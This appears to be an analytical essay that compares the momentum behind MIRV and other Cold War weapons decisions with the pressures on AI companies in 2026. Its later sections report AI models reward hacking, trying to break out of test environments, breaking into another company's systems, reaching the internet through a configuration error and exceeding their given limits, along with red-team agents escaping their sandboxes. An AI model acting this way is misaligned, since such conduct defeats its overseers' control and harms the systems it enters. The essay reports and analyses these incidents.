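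But China gave up less by waiting than the dates suggest. Early estimates put the DF-5's CEP at one to two nautical miles, and China made up for this with a single warhead of 4 to 5 megatons. With a CEP of one nautical mile, a 5-megaton warhead has a lethality (K) of about 2.9, and a 500-kiloton warhead only about 0.6. With a CEP of 400 metres, which Lewis thinks China had probably reached by 2015, the smaller warhead's lethality rises to about 13. Before its guidance improved, MIRVs would have made the DF-5 much weaker against any hard target. They would not have helped against cities either, because three 500-kiloton warheads destroy only about two-thirds of the area that one 5-megaton warhead does.

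Lewis puts more weight on how Chinese leaders thought about deterrence. They wanted a force that other countries would recognise as modern and that could strike back, but they cared much less about comparing numbers, so they tried to match the other powers' technologies and not their quantities. While Mao was alive, China had no formal nuclear planning in the Western sense, and its missile force began to work out how it would use ICBMs only in the early 1980s. The Pentagon had wanted MIRVs partly because it had more targets than its missiles could cover, but China had no comparable target list. China had also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which gave it little reason to prepare an attack on enemy silos.

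China's missile force was a weak service, and money was short while Deng Xiaoping reformed the economy. In the 1980s the government stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, as part of a general shift of defence factories to civilian work. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, having carried out 45 tests compared with 1,054 by the United States. Lewis thinks that without testing China would struggle to design warheads small enough for its other missiles. Both decisions made it harder to build MIRVs in large numbers, though neither was aimed at them.

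By 2015 Chinese missile guidance was better and the old DF-5 warheads needed replacing. Chinese experts also worried about American missile defences, and a missile carrying several warheads and some decoys would have a better chance of getting past them. Zhao and Logan found that Chinese engineers pointed out that all the other major nuclear powers used MIRVs. Chinese analysts took American determination to keep the ability to use MIRVs as evidence that they were the future.

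Not all Chinese engineers accepted the missile-defence argument. One at a leading rocket institute wrote that a salvo of single-warhead missiles would do far better than MIRVs carrying the same number of warheads. Zhao and Logan think the two would probably do about equally well against interceptors that destroy a warhead by hitting it, but that MIRVs are cheaper. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, noted that the United States still had no defence that a president could trust to stop even a limited Chinese strike.

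Lewis's account partly supports York's technological explanation. China added warheads to the DF-5 mostly because its engineers had learned how and because modern powers had done the same, and it left the strategy for later. Its leaders' ideas delayed the weapon and kept the numbers small but did not prevent it.

By common estimates, China had about 260 warheads when Lewis wrote. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, estimate that it had about 620 in January 2026, and more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia. Lewis calculated that China would need at least 800 warheads to aim two at each American silo, and he thought this was probably about the most it might ever deploy. China is still some way from being able to target the silos like this, because it keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles.

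### India's laboratories

India's path to MIRVs fits the momentum explanation better than China's. In the book by Krepon and colleagues, Rajesh Basrur and Jaganath Sankaran called the Indian move "slow and unstoppable". They named China's modernisation as the main outside cause, and said that parts of India's armed forces and weapons laboratories wanted to replace a minimal deterrent with what they called a more credible one. They doubted that India would use MIRVs for counterforce, but expected it to deploy them because of technological momentum and because political leaders deferred to the defence scientists.

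India already had much of the necessary technology from its space program. In February 2017 an Indian rocket released 104 satellites on one flight. In March 2024 the Defence Research and Development Organisation, which runs the government's weapons laboratories, first tested its Agni-V missile with MIRVs. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the test.

Basrur and Sankaran made their forecast eight years before that test, so it is more impressive than an explanation made afterwards. But it does not show whether momentum or rivalry with China drove the program. The Agni-V can reach targets across China, and China had paraded its own multiple-warhead missile in 2015. Indian leaders may have approved the laboratories' plans because they agreed with them. India's restraint also consisted mostly of moving slowly. No Indian government seems to have ruled MIRVs out, so the scientists never had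 to overturn a refusal.

### Safeguard, finished and then closed

The United States gave up a well-supported weapon when it closed the Safeguard missile defense system, which Nixon had backed. The ABM Treaty had limited the system to two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one. The Army completed that site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and declared it fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut it down in February 1976.

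By then the government had already paid for construction, but Congress judged that the site wasn't worth even its running costs. The treaty allowed the site 100 interceptors, and thirteen Soviet SS-18 missiles with eight warheads each could have sent 104 warheads at it. An attacker could also have made the interceptors useless by destroying the radars first.

So MIRVs helped to end Safeguard, as did a treaty that limited it to a size too small to matter. MIRVs faced neither problem, because the Soviet Union built nothing that made them useless and the arms agreements of the 1970s let the United States deploy all it had planned. Congress refused to fund Safeguard because it considered the system ineffective, not dangerous. The case still counts against strong versions of the momentum argument, because the contractors, the Army command and the billions already spent could not save the system.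 The military kept Safeguard's long-range radar to give warning of attack.

### One warhead in each silo

In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, the first treaty to ban all MIRVs on land-based missiles. Like Potter's proposal of 1977, it let both navies keep theirs. Russia had more to lose, because the Soviet Union had relied much more heavily on land-based missiles than the United States. The Russian parliament did not approve the treaty until 2000, and then only on the condition that the United States keep the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

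The United States did most of what START II required anyway. It retired the MX, its largest MIRVed ICBM, in 2005. The Air Force later moved some of the MX's warheads to Minuteman III, according to *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, an article on the defence news site TWZ. In 2010 the Obama administration announced that every Minuteman III would carry a single warhead, because silo-based missiles with several warheads could make a nuclear balance less stable. The Air Force finished the conversion in June 2014, 44 years after the first Minuteman III entered service.

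The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives compliance with New START as another reason. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed more than one warhead per ICBM, and Russia kept MIRVs on many of its ICBMs while the treaty was in force, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* is wrong to claim that New START limited ICBMs to one warhead each.

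But the limit on total warheads did favour single-warhead missiles on the American side. Four hundred Minutemen with three warheads each would have used 1,200 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, leaving 350 for submarines and bombers. A government that trusted its submarines to survive an attack would rather put the warheads there. The United States gave up MIRVs on land, but Russia kept them under the same treaty because it deployed fewer missiles and bombers and needed MIRVs to reach the same total.

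Some American officers disliked the change. In the mid-2000s, when the government already planned to reduce Minuteman III to one warhead, Strategic Command proposed leaving several on the missiles of one squadron. Lewis writes that no target required this. The command worried in the abstract that the Air Force would lose the practical ability to put multiple warheads back on the whole force. This is about as close to pure momentum as the MIRV record gets, because the command wanted to keep a capability for its own sake. Congress stopped the proposal by refusing to fund it, but later required the Air Force to keep the ability to restore the warheads.

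### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team, told senators that an extension would spare the United States a "rapid upload campaign" by Russia while Washington prepared for China's build-up, TWZ reported. President Trump rejected the Russian offer.

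Uploading means putting more warheads on existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, written as the treaty expired, estimates how many each side could add:

| Force | Extra warheads possible |
|---|---|
| American ICBMs | up to 400 |
| American submarines | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 more realistically |
| Russian ICBMs | about 400 |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 |

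American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and can carry eight. The lower estimate for these missiles assumes that planners would not want to fill every one, because a submarine crew could then not make a small strike. About half the Minuteman missiles have a type of re-entry vehicle that can be carried three to a missile. Restoring multiple warheads to the Minuteman force would take a lot of money, staff and time, all of which the Air Force is short of. Some missiles would also need new buses.

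Within days of New START's expiry, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. The Navy had closed four launch tubes on each submarine to comply with the treaty, and in 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them. The Federation of American Scientists expected that to take several months, if not years, so the work had probably just started.

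The government's plans for Minuteman III were less clear. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* listed MIRVs on ICBMs among the options the government was considering. In TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that the military could do it and that the decision would go to the president. In March 2026 the Air Force test-launched a Minuteman III with two re-entry vehicles, but this is weak evidence of a new policy because it had already flown three at a time in 2023 and 2024, while the treaty was still in force. By late November 2026 the government had not announced a decision to put more warheads on the missiles.

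No new limit was in sight either. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for it and announced no plans for arms control talks. Trump wanted a treaty that included China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explained that China had little reason to accept limits when the other two countries each had more than 5,000 warheads.

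### Why some restraints lasted longer

Restraint was easiest where nobody in the armed forces strongly needed the weapon. Chinese officers had no long list of targets, and American planners could put the Minuteman warheads on submarines instead. A shortage of money also slowed China's MIRV program and helped end Safeguard. Leaders' doctrine mattered in China and in the American decision of 2010, but doctrine alone did not keep MIRVs out of any arsenal permanently.

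Treaties often did more through their side effects than through direct bans. The one treaty that would have banned land-based MIRVs never took effect. A limit on interceptors helped close the Safeguard missile defense system, a limit on total warheads encouraged the United States to remove MIRVs from its silos, and a ban on nuclear tests made it harder for China to shrink its warheads.

Missile defence has repeatedly discouraged governments from limiting MIRVs. Russia dropped START II when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Chinese experts cited American interceptors as a reason for MIRVs. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield with weapons in space, would be incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability. It suggests Washington could offer to limit them in return for Chinese concessions.

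Restraint also lasted longer when a government got rid of the weapon itself. After Safeguard closed, the United States did not install interceptors to defend its territory again until 2004. Retiring the MX left the Air Force without a missile that could carry ten warheads. By contrast, the Minuteman III now carries one warhead but is the same missile that used to carry three, and the Air Force expects to keep it in service until at least 2050.

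## Do AI companies face the pressures that carried MIRV forward?

The companies that build the most capable AI models face versions of most of the pressures that kept MIRV going, and some of those pressures are stronger now. The best evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published a prospectus for selling shares to the public in October 2026. Nearly a third of the document lists risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers have reason to list every danger, since a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. OpenAI, a close rival, has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so Anthropic may not be typical.

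### Several routes to the same model

York argued that if someone had blocked one route to MIRV, the work would have continued along others. His argument is doubtful for MIRV but fits AI much better, because several companies are building nearly the same thing with separate funding, and no single official approves their budgets.

Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reported chess-style ratings of AI models, based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, and the best from xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of it. By the usual chess formula, a 22-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 53 times in 100. They would prefer it to an answer from the best model of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, about 61 times in 100.

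Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real gap may be wider, because open models seem to do worse on tests their developers have not seen.

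But if the leaders stopped, followers who are four months behind might take longer than that to reach the same point, because they learn from the leaders. Some train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, and all of them can see from the leaders' products what is possible. If the leading companies slowed down together, the others might slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

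The companies also share suppliers. Anthropic warned investors that it depends on advanced chips from Taiwan, especially from the manufacturer TSMC, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its main rivals depend on the same few chipmakers. A government with power over chips could therefore slow many companies at once, much as one Secretary of Defense could have refused MIRVs to both services. The United States already restricts chip exports to China for a similar reason.

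### A pledge to pause, and what replaced it

In AI, action and reaction is easiest to see in Anthropic's safety policy. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes how the company replaced that promise in February 2026.

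Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

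Anthropic conceded in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The Pentagon had reasoned similarly about Soviet missile defences that it expected but never saw.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. An appendix covers three situations:

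| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
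| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some have poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the listed situations, which is much weaker than a promise. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When McNamara's planners lacked information about Moscow, they assumed the worst plausible case. Anthropic's policy similarly releases the company from its promise to delay when it lacks information about rivals.

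This became a practical matter in November 2026. Anthropic considers its threshold for "highly capable" met if, among other possibilities, it sees or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress. On 10 November the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A safety document from the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model fell short.

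If such a model is now imminent, the first promise in the table depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon build one. That would be hard to claim, because Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Anthropic's argument for the change is sound but limited, because every developer can use it, including those the others consider careless. The company has tied its support for an industry-wide pause to the same condition. Fortune (2026) reports that it would want several well-funded laboratories, in several countries, to stop on the same terms.

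AI companies have two advantages that Washington and Moscow lacked. They can buy one another's products and test them the day they are released, whereas American planners had to model Soviet interceptors on their own Nike Zeus. Unreleased models stay hidden, however. The leading American companies also answer to one government, which could order them all to slow down. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so the closest competition is among Americans, as York said was also true in the early years of MIRV.

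Competition may also encourage safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and nothing in the MIRV record resembles it. The main difficulty, which he admits, is that the strategy works best for the leading company, and being ahead speeds up the whole field.

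### Money spent and money promised

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic mostly rents its computing power from firms like these, so readers of its accounts can separate what it has spent from what it has promised to spend. The main figures appear in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

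| Anthropic | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Mint |
| Spending on computing, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion | thezvi |
| Promised in purchases and leases | $895.4 billion | National Law Review |
| Further possible payments, not in that total | $150–175 billion | National Law Review |

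Anthropic's computing commitments come to about a hundred times what it spent on computing in half a year. They run as far as 2045, and some are firmer than others. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) relays a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, which put the total at $518 billion or more over a decade, with about 80 per cent owed whether or not Anthropic used the computers.

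Such contracts affect a decision to stop just as money already spent does. If Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage", cancelling a training run doesn't save that money. The next model then looks cheap, because its largest cost is due either way. Anthropic would not be committing the sunk-cost fallacy by using computers it has to pay for anyway. A missile order was easier to escape, because the Pentagon could have halted production partway and saved much of the cost of the remaining missiles.

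Anthropic could afford to pause for now, because at its early 2026 rate of spending, its cash would pay for about seven years of computing even with no revenue. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, and at that rate the same cash would last about 15 months. Pausing would therefore cost the company less now than in a few years, as Hughes's idea of technological momentum would predict.

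Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 came largely from an accounting rule that records a loss when notes that investors can convert into shares rise in value. The operating results in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) are a better measure. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion.

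Customers put a pressure on AI companies that the MIRV programme did not face. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The price of a given quality of AI output has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024. At Vercel, a service that passes software developers' requests to various models, open models handled more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A company that stopped releasing models could keep selling its old ones, but probably for less each month. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals.

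A short pause in training might cost less than these figures suggest. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply, yet at least two-thirds of what it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. During a pause, it could rent some of that computing power to customers. The main cost would come later, when rivals were selling newer models.

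The Pentagon was the only buyer for MIRV, so it could end the work by refusing to pay. No customer has that power over an AI company, because if one business objected to a model and stopped paying for it, thousands of others would still be buying. AI companies' suppliers also have more reason to keep orders coming than Boeing or Lockheed had. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If Anthropic slowed down, they could lose computing and resale revenue and see their shares in it fall in value, but they could also gain as competitors.

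### When the product does the research

Like the Air Force with Minuteman III, AI companies have the staff and equipment to keep proposing better versions, and their product can also help build the next one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the company used its own models for the ratings, so the figure is rough.

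Coding has changed most. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

Progress does seem to be speeding up, though. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Researchers estimated that the use of AI in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That estimate is uncertain because companies were also spending far more on computing, and the two causes are hard to separate.

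When progress is faster, a delay of the same length leaves a company further behind its rivals. In its policy, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and better methods make it three times as effective, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, two such years would fit into one, and the effective scale would grow 81-fold. Suppose one company loses six weeks, roughly the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026, while an equal rival carries on. The rival ends up with about 1.3 times the company's effective scale at the slower pace and about 1.7 times at the faster pace.

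AI differs most from MIRV in that it can help engineers design its successor, which a Minuteman III could not do. Thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan for AI systems to build their own successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Yet in his November essay Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent this process, known as recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if he wants a rule that binds everyone and expects to race until there is one, much as McNamara warned of a "mad momentum" while buying MIRVs.

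### Who wants the next model?

The most advanced AI models attract at least as wide a range of supporters as MIRV did. Sales staff want them because customers pay for new ones, and suppliers want their machines in use. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, hopes AI will speed up medicine and thinks it would be dangerous for authoritarian states to build it first.

The people most worried about AI also have a reason to want stronger models, because they need them for research on making AI safe. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". The exchange that followed, reported in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, shows how differently people can read the same company. Calvin listed its chip-design team, its huge computing deals and its spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied with restraints that had required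 some sacrifice, such as strict filters on biological questions, a delayed model and support for controls on chip exports. Thezvi accepts that these were sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

AI companies have so many reasons to build the next model that weakening one may not change much. If Chinese developers fell years behind, the commercial reasons would remain. Potter found the arguments for MIRV similarly flexible.

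Power over the decision is much more concentrated than it was in the Pentagon, though. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will share control of 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. New shareholders will therefore be unable to use their votes to make the company go faster. They can sell their shares, and the company may need more of their money, but if it decides to continue, the founders would find it hard to blame bargaining between offices.

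The theory of deliberate choice fits AI companies fairly well. Their leaders explain in public why they are going ahead, whereas the Pentagon added a silo-destroying mission to Poseidon and told its own missile office little about it.

### Is this an arms race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, and that this threat could deter a reckless bid for dominance as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Matthijs Maas was more hopeful in a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, arguing that organised groups of experts had helped to bring nuclear weapons under control and might do the same for AI. The MIRV case supports him, since few arms control experts knew about the programme in 1965 and it went ahead. AI's critics know far more,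 because millions of people use the models and the companies publish information about the models' risks. But Anthropic keeps its most valuable research methods secret and has built restricted computing clusters to protect them.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, rejected the "arms race" label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) because military spending on AI was too small to fit the usual scholarly definition, which requires unusually fast growth in arms, and because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon. He still worried that fear of rivals would lead governments to use AI systems before testing them properly.

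Scharre's first objection is much weaker today when applied to companies. Wohlstetter denied that there was a nuclear arms race partly because American spending on strategic forces was falling. Spending on AI data centres rose by more than three-quarters in a single year, so by that test AI is more of a race than MIRV was, though hardly any of that money buys weapons. Scharre's second objection is stronger. A treaty could have banned MIRVs without taking anything useful from the public, but an AI model that helps a criminal break into a network may also help the network's owner find the flaw. Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous model has to explain what its users would lose.

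Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, objected for a different reason in Time in 2023. The side that gets ahead in an ordinary arms race gains something, but she argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so hurrying could make everyone lose. She compared the companies to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprinting might break the ice under everyone.

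A simple example shows when she is right. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a company, and that an accident would ruin everyone and leave it with 0. If two companies are both careful, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 30 per cent chance of causing an accident and otherwise wins, so rushing is worth 7 on average. If coming second is worth 6, being careful is worth 8 on average, and the company should be careful. If coming second is worth nothing, being careful is worth only 5, and the company should rush.

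So a lot depends on how bad it is to come second, and companies have an interest in believing it is very bad. The remark about safety from second place suggests Anthropic believes it. But in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei wrote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

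## Have AI companies stopped or slowed when they saw danger?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work several times in 2026, usually for a few weeks. Each company decided alone when to stop and when to start again. The main cases were:

| When | Company | What prompted it | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Its Mythos model was very good at hacking | Public release of Mythos | About four months |
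| April | Anthropic | Flawed training tasks were piling up | Changes to those tasks | About a month |
| July and August | OpenAI | Its agents broke into another company's systems, and its Astra model looked dangerous | Some training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its models got into outside systems during tests | Riskier training and some hacking tests | Several weeks |
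| September | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its best models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | A model overstepped its limits in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | No incident | Start of its next big training run | At least six weeks |

### Anthropic in the spring

Many of these cases involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts practice tasks and gets a reward for each success. Some models find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. In February Anthropic noticed signs of it in Mythos Preview and threw away three days of training, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By spring its teams were producing practice tasks faster than reviewers could check them. In April the company froze all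 changes to the tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and fixed those before putting them back.

To study how much harm such tasks could do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not go as far, and neither did several models that Anthropic has released. The result suggests that the April freeze was worthwhile, though Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself.

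Anthropic gave up the most when it held back its Mythos model. In April it said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reported. Amodei later estimated that holding the model back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. Anthropic also had a selfish reason for caution, because it thought well-resourced attackers would want to steal the model. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back. Even so, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

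### The summer break-ins

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then resumed the work in stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

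On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's safety rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and it voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing progress on one of its models for this reason.

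OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August under stricter security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller runs, but it judged Astra safe enough to release soon. In tests that tempted models to attack the systems around them, an earlier model tried to 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

OpenAI reported that the slowdown caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But a lot of research continued. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. An experiment can be tiny, so this does not show how much computing the researchers used.

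On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during tests by an outside partner. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of the reinforcement learning.

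### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed when, on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the time to attack its own defences. It told teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they did, finding unknown software flaws, moving from one system to another and reaching the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors noticing. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

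That month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. About two months later, by late November, OpenAI had released another model, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted better security and better evidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei wrote that no actual or suspected security incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic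 says it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems, and it is moving more than 100 people from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work.

Smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

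Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, as a risk to investors. The company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. (The blog concedes that index funds had to buy them that day.)

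The prospectus makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The November releases are weak evidence against the delay, because a company that delays pre-training loses part of next year's product but can keep selling this year's. Still, only Anthropic knows how firm the November date was.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for more coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its staff signed.

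In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Two plans might have had a similar effect. The White House wanted to vet the most advanced models before companies released them widely, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test models from the whole industry.

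*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up AI research, and in the attack on Hugging Face a large group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him, because people could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

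His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, which would need government help because the law makes some coordination between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed.

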